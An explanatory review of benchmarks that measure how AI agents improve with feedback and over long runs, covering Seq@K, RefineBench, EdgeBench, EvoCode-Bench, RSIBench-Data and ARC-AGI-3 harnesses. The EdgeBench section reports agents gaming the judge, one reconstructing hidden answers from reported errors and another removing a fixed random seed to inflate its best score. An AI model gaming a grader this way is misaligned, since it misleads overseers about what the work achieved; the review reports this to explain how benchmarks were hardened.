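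The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the contrast between the two correlations suggests. The 95% interval around −0.08 runs from −0.47 to +0.31, which allows for a moderate relationship in either direction. It also treats the 26 combinations as independent, although the same models and benchmarks recur. The analysis omits the coding tasks. On AdvancedIF, nearly every run ended in success, so a model's gain depends mostly on how low it started. For each combination, the researchers used the feedback setting with the highest Seq@5 on the same tasks, which inflates the sequential scores.

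The individual results are stronger evidence that feedback helps in ways resampling can't. In 11 of the 26 combinations, four more independent attempts added no successes, but feedback produced gains of 7 to 70 points. Opus 4.7 solved none of ten RSA tasks in five independent attempts, but solved seven with feedback.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems with a teacher model's comments over several turns. Its score on linguistic puzzles with feedback, which were not part of the training, rose from 42% to 56%. Training on single answers to mathematics problems left that score at about 42%. On two other benchmarks, the multi-turn training added only 3 to 4 points, and single-answer training again added almost nothing. Developers can therefore improve a model's use of feedback without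 improving its first answers as much, and a rise in an iterative score may reflect such training.

### What models do with a critique

A final score doesn't show whether a model tried to follow its feedback. In the coding runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code. An identical program will fail the same tests again, so resubmitting it wastes an attempt that could have gone to a fresh sample.

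Other revisions change the wrong part of the response. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline unrelated questions, and the user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered, then received feedback that it should have declined. In every revision it kept arguing about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, and it failed all five attempts.

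To estimate how common such failures are, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It rated 22% as meeting none of the remaining requests, 34% as meeting some and 44% as meeting all. Revisions that met none almost never passed. Some that met every request also failed, because the revision broke something that had worked before. This happened mostly on AdvancedIF and DKR, where an answer has to satisfy many criteria.

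One DKR run shows the problem over several attempts. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast while meeting 18 requirements. It failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16 on the first attempt; 8, 11 and 16 on the second; 4 and 16 on the third; and only 4 on the fourth. On the fifth, it met requirement 4 but failed 11 again.

Language models assigned these labels. A second Claude model chose the same category for 80% of a sample of revisions, but agreement was lower on DKR. Three of the models that wrote the revisions were also Claude models. The researchers hid the models' names and the verifier's verdicts. This reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't rule out shared misreadings.

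Models also improve at different rates. On DKR, Gemini 3 Flash went from 3% to 23% with its first revision and finished at 27%, whereas Opus 4.7 went from 0% to 17% and finished at 50%. Gemini would lead if the benchmark allowed two attempts, but Opus would be well ahead with five. However, the two models received different kinds of critique, and the timing of another model's gains changed markedly when the researchers altered its feedback.

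### How much the feedback gives away

On DKR, the researchers measured the share of initially failed criteria that a model met in its best later attempt. Independent retries without feedback already produced a share of 36.5%. The share was 34.4% with binary feedback and 36.8% with critiques from a model that had not seen the grading criteria. It rose to 73.8% when the critic had seen them.

Opus 4.7 repaired 26% of the failed criteria after a critique from an uninformed critic, compared with 37% in independent retries without a critique. With 30 tasks per model, the difference may be chance, but an uninformed critic can plausibly direct a model's effort to things that the grader doesn't check.

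The large gain comes from the informed critic, whose comments reveal part of what the grader will look for, as do raw verdicts and failed tests. Yen and colleagues defend this kind of feedback because users often tell an agent exactly how its work falls short. Seq@5 with such feedback is a reasonable estimate of how an agent performs with a well-informed user, but a much weaker estimate of how it performs when it has to work out the requirements for itself.

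Using a model as the grader adds another problem, because over several attempts the model being tested may learn to satisfy the grader's particular interpretation of a rule. By default, Sonnet 4.6 grades the AdvancedIF attempts, including its own, and it climbs from last place to joint first. Simple favouritism is unlikely to explain this, since the same grader put it last without feedback. But in the podcast run, the grader applied one requirement less strictly in later attempts, so part of that improvement came from the change in grading.

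How the history of attempts is stored also affects the score. Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary lowered success by 14 points on HealthBench and by 6 to 7 points on DKR and ResearchRubrics, but made little difference on AdvancedIF and the coding tasks. Comparing Seq@K scores therefore requires a description of the feedback, the grader and the history used for each.

### Mistakes that survive near-perfect feedback

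If a model fails after feedback, the feedback may have been poor or the model may not have used it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to separate these explanations by making the feedback as good as possible. A solver model answers a question, and a feedback model explains what went wrong, using the correct answer and, where one exists, the full solution. A filter masks the final answer if it appears in the feedback. The solver gets up to ten rounds. The five solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication.

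Explanations helped more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini and about 47% with binary feedback. But accuracy usually climbed for two to four rounds and then rose much more slowly. Each solver's target was the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly, so the target already allows for bad explanations. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below their target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

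OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still hadn't solved. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and the version of Claude, to the solver not following clear and accurate feedback. In a sample of these labels, human checkers agreed with 96%. The 100% figures come from AIME and GPQA, where few problems remained unsolved. On MMLU Pro, a larger multiple-choice test, poor feedback accounted for about 30% of the failures.

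A GPQA question has four options, so a solver that ruled out each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. With binary feedback and ten attempts, Maverick reached only about 86%. Jiang and colleagues observed that solvers on multiple-choice tests often stayed with one or two options after learning that they were wrong. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed improved accuracy, but it still fell short of the target. The researchers could not explain the failures by the models' confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the length of the problem, and different models repeatedly failed on different questions.

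Qwen3 Coder Flash's repeated submissions in the newer study look like the same failure, but Sonnet 4.6 never repeated a failed program and solved nearly every coding task. In both studies, explanations helped more than a bare verdict. Resistance to feedback seems to be a common weakness that some later models have largely overcome on short programs. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the models have improved.

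### Finding the fault or repairing it

A model may be able to correct an answer but fail to detect that it needs correcting. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The study gave 34 models five turns, either to improve their answers without help or to revise them after seeing which criteria they had failed.

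Without feedback, the models hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. When Claude Opus 4.1 was shown the criteria it had failed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. The smallest models remained weak even with this feedback, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%.

Two further experiments suggest that models have difficulty finding the faults in their answers. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the whole checklist but no verdict on its answer, and it reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. In the other, the models received feedback on half of the criteria and corrected most of what it mentioned, but still struggled with the remaining criteria. This agrees closely with the DKR result, in which critiques helped only when the critic knew the criteria.

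RefineBench also confirms, on a much larger set of problems, that feedback can reverse a ranking. GPT-5 scored 27.5% on its first answers and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 8.4%, but after four rounds of feedback Claude had 93.3% and GPT-5 had 79.0%. The benchmark has no baseline of independent attempts, so some of the gain may be luck, although luck is unlikely to account for rises of 50 to 85 points. A more serious limit is that the feedback gives the exact criteria the grader will apply next. Near-perfect scores therefore show that strong models can work through a list of corrections, which is much easier than reviewing a legal essay.

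### Twelve turns without a verdict

Some repeated attempts involve no real feedback. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran four models through 12 turns on 50 tasks each in mathematics, data-science code and scientific ideas. From the second turn on, the model saw only its previous output and an instruction, which could be vague, such as to improve the solution, or specific, such as to explain each step in more detail. The model was not shown the original task again or told whether its answer was right.

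On code, the stronger models did best on their first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 passed up to 90% of the tasks, and pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Much of the decline is probably due to the missing task description, since a model that can't see the requirements may remove something the tests need. The result suggests that unguided polishing can make code worse, but it gives little evidence about how well models debug from failed tests.

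Accuracy on the mathematics problems improved over the 12 turns, mostly in the later ones. Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. When instructed to explain each step, Llama reached 82%, which is surprisingly high for a small model on problems selected for their difficulty. A Gemini model judged whether the answers matched the correct ones, so the result needs to be confirmed with an exact check.

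Javaji and colleagues and the newer study both found that a specific request helps more than a vague one and that revision can undo correct work. Javaji and colleagues score each of 12 turns separately, which reveals these losses, whereas a Seq@K score can never fall. In one run on a mathematics problem whose answer was 14, Claude wrote 15 twice, corrected itself at the third turn, kept the right answer until the sixth, and then returned to 15 for the rest of the run. Seq@12 would have stopped this run at the third turn and counted it as a success, although a user who waited for the final answer would have received the wrong one.

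## How performance changes over long runs

A model may take a few minutes to make five attempts at a short program. Developers now also leave agents to work on one task for hours, and an agent can submit hundreds of versions in that time. EdgeBench, which ByteDance's research group Seed released in July 2026, tracks agents for at least 12 hours per task. In the EdgeBench paper, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim that average performance over such runs follows a simple mathematical law, and that the speed at which agents learn during a run doubles about every three months.

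### A 12-hour run, step by step

The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. The recorded estimates of expert effort average 57 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. Zhu and colleagues looked for tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score. They have published 51 of the tasks.

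In one task, the agent has to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It receives the raw data from two detectors and must produce a waveform and a spectrogram for each, plus curves for the speed and separation of the two colliding black holes. A run goes as follows:

1. The agent starts in an isolated environment with the data, the instructions and tools for local checks. It can write and run programs there as often as it likes. The environment contains none of the hidden grading material.
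2. When the agent wants an official score, it submits its files to a separate judge. The harness copies them into a second environment, runs the hidden evaluation and returns whatever feedback the task allows.
3. The agent revises its work and submits again. In this task it has to wait 120 seconds between submissions.
4. Every 30 minutes, the harness also takes a snapshot of the agent's files and has the judge score it. The agent never sees these results, which let the researchers track progress between submissions.
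5. If the agent stops early or the connection to the model fails, the harness restarts it until the 12 hours are over.

GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions on this task, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mostly in jumps. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after the judge's feedback had shown that the black-hole curves were the main weakness. GPT-5.5 concentrated on calibrating its model of the two black holes and raised the score for the curves from 64 to 89. The curves count for 30% of the total, so the overall score rose by 7.4 points. Both spectrograms still scored poorly at the end, at 43 and 45.

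An agent can also learn a lot about the judge from hundreds of submissions. While developing the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent had calculated the hidden answers to a fluid-dynamics task from the errors reported for more than 400 submissions. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution that modelled the physics scored 0.165. In a task based on the game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks, and they limit the number of submissions and the detail of the feedback.

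### The curve and its parameters

Five models each made three 12-hour runs per task. The researchers took the best-so-far score at each moment of every run and averaged it over all the tasks. They describe the resulting curve with the formula

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^b)

- t is the time since the start of the run, and S(t) is the average best-so-far score at that time.
- Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
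- tmid is the time at which the curve reaches half of that ceiling.
- b sets how sharply the score rises. A larger b concentrates the rise in a shorter period around tmid.

Suppose that Smax is 60, tmid is one hour and b is 0.8. At two hours, (1/2)^0.8 is about 0.574, so the score is 60 / 1.574, or about 38. The score is about 22 at half an hour, 30 at one hour, 45 at four hours, 50 at eight hours and 53 at 12 hours. If b were 1.6, with the same ceiling and midpoint, the score would be only about 15 at half an hour but 45 at two hours. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis, where every doubling of time takes up the same distance.

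| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | Fitted Smax | Fitted tmid (hours) | Fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

Every model reached at least two thirds of its 12-hour score within two hours. GPT-5.4's later scores may be somewhat low because its service had more interruptions than GPT-5.5's, especially after the sixth hour.

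The fitted ceilings are a poor guide to which model is best. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the highest ceiling but came fourth at 12 hours. According to the fitted curves, it would overtake Opus 4.8 only after about two weeks of continuous work, much longer than any run in the study. Zhu and colleagues caution against treating Smax as an absolute limit on performance.

### How much a close fit proves

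The formula fits the averages closely. R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is at least 0.997 for each of the five models. It is at least 0.993 in longer experiments, which lasted 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour runs, it predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point.

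Such close fits are not very surprising, because a best-so-far score can never fall and tends to flatten as improvements become harder to find. Averaging about 400 runs per model removes most of the irregularities, so many flexible rising curves would fit well. The prediction was also fairly easy, because even a forecast of no change would have missed by only 2.0 to 4.5 points, the amount the models' scores rose between the sixth and twelfth hours.

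Zhu and colleagues compared their formula, the log-sigmoid, with three other S-shaped curves. Its typical error was 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, versus 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 for the others. Even a straight line on the logarithmic time axis, with one parameter fewer, was off by only 0.717 points. The differences among the S-curves, about a hundredth of a point, are too small to show which formula is right. The researchers acknowledge this, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because it follows from their theory of how agents learn.

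The same curve can arise with no learning at all. Suppose that each task is pass/fail and that an agent has a constant chance per hour, λ, of stumbling on the solution. By time t it has solved the task with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Tasks differ in difficulty, so suppose that λ follows an exponential distribution across tasks, with an average of 1/tmid. The average score is then

1 − tmid / (tmid + t) = 1 / (1 + tmid / t),

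which is the log-sigmoid with b equal to 1. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks produce the formula for any b between 0 and 1, and all five fitted values fall in that range. A good fit is therefore compatible with agents that learn from every submission and with agents that only keep guessing.

### The theory and its assumptions

The theory treats a task as a network of score units, such as the individual tests that a program can pass. Earning some units helps the agent earn others. For example, a program that runs makes debugging possible, and a proven lemma can be used in the next proof. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned. The rate of progress depends on both x, which the agent can build on, and 1 − x, which remains to be earned. If every part of the network helps every other part about equally, this rate is proportional to x(1 − x). The product is 0.09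 when x is 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 again at 90%, so the score rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, which gives the S shape.

The logarithm comes from a second assumption, that each step up in difficulty multiplies the necessary search by the same factor. If that factor is two, an agent that searches at a steady rate has to double its total time to climb each step. Together these assumptions give

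dx / d(log t) = b · x(1 − x),

and the solution of this equation is the formula for S(t), with x equal to S(t)/Smax.

The derivation requires several other conditions. An agent must never lose a unit it has earned. This always holds for a best-so-far score, but with other scores an agent can easily lose units by damaging its own files. The network must have no serious bottlenecks, such as a difficult lemma that every later step of a proof depends on. No single unit may account for much of the score, and the ceiling must stay fixed during the run. The tasks must also reach their midpoints at about the same time and progress at about the same speed.

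This last condition is the hardest to reconcile with the data. Some tasks in EdgeBench show steady gains, while others show long plateaus or sudden jumps, and the six task families have different average curves. An average of S-curves with scattered midpoints still rises smoothly, but it generally isn't a log-sigmoid. Zhu and colleagues say the law could fail if these conditions don't hold, and they present the theory as one mechanism that would be enough to produce the curve.

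One test of the theory is where progress is fastest on a logarithmic time axis. The theory predicts that this happens at half of the ceiling, whereas two of the rival curves predict about 37% and 63%. For three of the five models, however, the fitted midpoint falls within the first hour, so most of a 12-hour run covers only the upper half of the S-curve. Measuring more often in the first hour would test the theory better than running longer.

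### One long run against six short ones

To test whether long runs offer more than repeated chances to get lucky, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions with the same 12-hour limit. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six two-hour runs, each from scratch, and only the best score counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

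The difference of 6.9 points is good evidence that continuing did more than give the agent extra chances. It is less clear how much of it comes from learning, because each restarted agent had to study the task and build a first working version again, so part of the advantage is saved labour. The experiment also only tested two-hour restarts, and two six-hour runs might have come closer to the continuous score. It covers one model and about an eighth of the tasks.

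Another experiment varied the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a window of 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12. The larger window may have helped from the start by letting the agent keep more of a large project in view. If it had mainly helped the agent remember early feedback late in the run, the gap should have widened over time.

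The larger context window may also account for Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 ran mainly with the million-token window, while GPT-5.5 had a window about a quarter that size. Opus 4.8 led by 2.9 points at 12 hours, which is less than the effect of the larger window on the 42 tasks.

On 14 tasks, the researchers also tried repeatedly restarting the conversation while keeping the model's files and a progress file, to which the harness added the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with restarts and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1, respectively. These averages are uncertain because GPT-5.5's scores on individual tasks moved by more than 20 points in both directions. Still, they give no sign that losing the conversation did much harm as long as the files and notes survived, so much of the benefit of a long run may come from the saved work.

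### Whether learning speed doubles every three months

Zhu and colleagues define learning speed as the number of points an agent gains in two hours. A model with more prior knowledge could start with a higher score, so they selected 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly, at about 7 points on average. They tested models released since September 2025, with three runs per task. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, which was released 221 days earlier. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on the best score so far, though newer models didn't consistently submit more often.

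An eightfold increase is three doublings, so these two models alone imply a doubling time of about 74 days. The published figure of about three months comes from a line through the two leading models at each release date. At 91 days per doubling, growth over the same period would have been 5.4-fold. The estimate therefore depends noticeably on which models it includes.

Seven months is also a short period for establishing an exponential trend. Two or three doublings can look much like a straight line, or like a single jump when developers began training models for long runs.

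The ratio is also sensitive to error because GPT-5-Codex's gain is small. The scale ends at 100 and the models start at about 7, so GPT-5.5 can have gained at most about 93 points, which means GPT-5-Codex gained fewer than 12. If the two gains were 32 and 4 points, an error of one point in the smaller gain would change the ratio from 8 to anything between 6.4 and 10.7, and the doubling time to between 65 and 83 days. The scale also limits how long such a trend can last. After a gain of 32 points, two more doublings would require a gain of 128, which is more than the roughly 93 points available.

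Points are arbitrary units, which is a general problem with score trends. Ten points in a formal proof are not comparable to ten points in a game, and a different marking scheme could give a different doubling time for the same work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, also reports doubling times, but for the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time humans need to do them.

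The two-hour limit favours agents that make quick progress. Over all 134 tasks, GLM-5.1 was 13 points behind Opus 4.8 after two hours, but over the next ten hours GLM-5.1 gained 11.4 points and Opus 4.8 gained 12.3. A measure based on those later hours would show the two models learning at almost the same speed. Models with similar first attempts may also differ in what they know, since one may know a good method from the start but need an hour to program it.

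The increase is probably too large to be a measurement artifact, and the rising share of useful submissions supports the claim that newer agents work more effectively. But the three-month doubling time was measured on 18 tasks over seven months, and there is little reason to assume it holds for other tasks or later models.

### Building on the agent's own work

EdgeBench keeps an agent's best score even if its later changes ruin the program, but people who use an agent to maintain software depend on the current version. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can keep a program working as new requirements arrive. It has 26 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 rounds of requirements, and the agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout. After each round, tests check the new requirements and all the earlier ones that still apply. The run ends at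 the first failure, and all the remaining rounds score zero.

The blog post *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one of the projects, a tool that builds software from several parts. In the first round, the tool must keep building the other parts when one fails. In the fifth, the user reverses this rule, so the tool must not start any new parts after a failure unless the user chooses an option that restores the old behaviour. The agent has to change the core of the program without breaking the features it added in the rounds between.

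Shen and colleagues ran 13 agents four times on each project and counted a round as passed if any of the four runs passed it. The average pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 36.4%, 26.9%, 22.8% and 21.3% in the next four. Opus 4.7, the best agent, finished only 42.3% of the projects. Results also became less consistent. All four runs passed in 31.4% of agent-project pairings in the first round, but in only 7.7% by the third.

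All 26 projects have at least five rounds, so the fall doesn't come from a change in which projects are counted. But the scoring rule ends a run when it fails, so the rate can't rise. The fall to 21.3% therefore doesn't show that agents get worse as they go. The same figures imply that 78% of the pairings that passed the first round also passed the second, and that 93% of those that passed the fourth also passed the fifth. This increase doesn't show that agents improve, because the pairings that reach later rounds are mostly stronger agents on easier projects.

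The researchers therefore added a control in which an agent attempts a single round, starting from a correct version of the project that the benchmark's engineers had prepared. Pass rates in this control stayed between 52% and 57% from the third round to the eighth, so the later requirements don't seem harder in themselves. Shen and colleagues conclude that problems in the agents' own earlier work cause much of the decline.

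The comparison overstates this effect. In the control, an agent has to succeed only once, whereas in a long run it has to pass five rounds in a row to get credit for the fifth. Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from correct code. However, this analysis evidently includes rounds that scored zero without an attempt, because the number of failures grows from 886 in the first round to 2,931 in the seventh, although fewer runs get that far. A fairer test would use only rounds that an agent reached with all its tests passing, and compare its success from its own code with its success from the engineers' code.

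Missed requirements accounted for 87% to 90% of failures among strong, middling and weak agents. Regressions, in which new work breaks something that used to work, were a notable problem mainly for the strongest agents. They made up 35% of those agents' failures in the second round, but that is only about six of 17 cases. Weaker agents often failed before they had built much that later changes could break. The blog post's conclusion that regressions are the real bottleneck therefore goes beyond the paper's evidence.

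The post also concludes that agents more than double their success when they keep a document of requirements. Four of the benchmark's projects included such documents by design, and the average score on those was 50.1, compared with about 21 on the others. Those four projects may have been easier for other reasons, and Shen and colleagues warn against drawing a causal conclusion from so few projects.

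*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on regressions. Its 20 programming tasks average more than 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes each. Agents preserved more than 98% of the existing functions on average, but they broke at least one in roughly 12% to 30% of cases, depending on the agent. A small amount of damage can make a program fail even when nearly everything still works. Agents improved only marginally when they could try again with the test results, and improved more when a person helped with the plan or during the work. In these experiments, which date from February 2026, the strongest agent used Opus 4.6 and completed 16.7% of the tasks.

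### Revising past the best result

In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to improve a separate language model by writing training data for it. Each attempt takes hours, and the feedback is difficult to interpret. The agent designs a set of training examples, a fixed service trains the model on them, and a fixed evaluation returns a score with records of what the model did. The agent then revises its data, and the next attempt starts from the original model. Each run is allowed about 16 hours, and $500 for training. Four agents each ran once on each of six benchmarks, for a total of 24 runs. Half of the runs had four or fewer valid attempts.

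A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 settings. In 23 settings, the agent continued after reaching its best score. Its final attempt scored below that best in 18 of these and matched it in the other five. Meng and colleagues conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't consistently use feedback to improve further.

The figure of 18 out of 23 does not by itself show a decline, because the researchers identified each peak after the run was over and no final attempt could have exceeded it. Comparing the results with chance is more useful. If the attempts in a run came in random order, the last would be the best in a quarter of runs with four attempts and a fifth of runs with five. Six of the 24 runs ended on their highest score, counting ties, which is about what random order would produce. At least one later attempt would also beat the first in 75% to 80% of such runs,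 ties aside, but here this happened in 58%. Most revisions seem to have had no consistent effect, with perhaps a slight advantage for the first attempt.

At least one improvement was far too large to be due to chance. On the mathematics competition AIME 2026, an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored below 15% for eight attempts, then jumped to 55% and peaked at 55.8%. Stopping the agent after a few failures would have prevented this improvement, so it is hard to tell during a run when to stop.

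An agent whose final attempt is weak can still submit an earlier version, but the time and money spent after its best attempt are wasted. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents spent between $24 and $97 on training after first reaching their best scores. The best scores are also uncertain. Across 12 settings, the score of the chosen version changed by 3.9 points on average when the researchers evaluated it again, and one result on the science test GPQA fell from 64% to 52%. A best score can reflect both real improvement and a lucky measurement, as with the best of five submissions in WeirdML.

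A best-so-far score can also rise throughout a run in which the agent achieves nothing useful. In a separate experiment, an agent built on the model Kimi K2.6 tried to train another copy of the model to do better on programming tasks. Over seven attempts, the best score rose from 8% to 22%. The version that scored 22% had been trained for only one step on a single short example. The model had scored 33% without any of this training.

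## How the harness and the budget change the score

On EdgeBench, a larger context window raised Opus 4.8's score by about four points after 12 hours, with no change to the model. Changing the harness can matter far more. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, on the same hidden tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A score therefore measures a model, a harness and a budget together, where the budget is any limit on the run, such as actions, tokens, time or money.

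The harness determines which tools the model has, such as running code or saving files, and how much of its own history it receives. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the history each time. When the history outgrows the context window, the harness can drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. Summaries lose information, and in the Seq@K study they lowered success on three benchmarks.

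Retries and stopping rules are also part of the harness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a setup for ARC-AGI-3 in which the controlling software normally restarts a level after the model loses, and each restart counts as one of the model's actions. A harness with a different rule could give the same model a different score. A run may end because the model succeeds, gives up, exhausts its budget, or triggers a rule against repeating itself.

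### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player must experiment to learn which object the keys control, how the other objects behave and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, of which 55 are for testing commercial models ("semi-private") and 55 are for a competition.

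Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that some people solved each game. A typical person may well fail several. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

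The score compares the model's number of actions on each level with a human baseline, h. This is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

If h is 10, a model earns 100% for completing a level in 10 actions, 25% for 20 actions, 1% for 100, and nothing if it doesn't complete the level. The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but its printed formula also squares the cap, which would raise it to 132%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the benchmark score is the average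 over all games.

The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for an hour or simulate a thousand moves before it acts without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience a model needs to learn a game, but not how much computing it needs.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that point would score only 4%. But the cutoff also affects the later levels, which carry most of the weight, because a model has to complete the levels in order. A model that needed six times the human number of actions to understand the first level would score nothing on the later ones, even if it would have played them well.

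### One model, two harnesses

At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize gave models no tools and a short prompt that told them only to play a game and win. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. Claude Opus 5's official score in July was 30.16%, according to Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write.

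Astra scored its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses on the semi-private games. The table rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
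|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. Oddly, within the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness can preserve.

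The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

### Which harness is fair

In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI argued for using the provider's own settings. It had found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 frames of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use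 these features because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its products. The company benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on hidden games found an even larger gain in points.

The argument for the Standard harness is that it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Its original objection was to harnesses built for particular games. It hired researchers to develop harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Such a harness can contain part of the solution, and the score then partly measures its builders' work.

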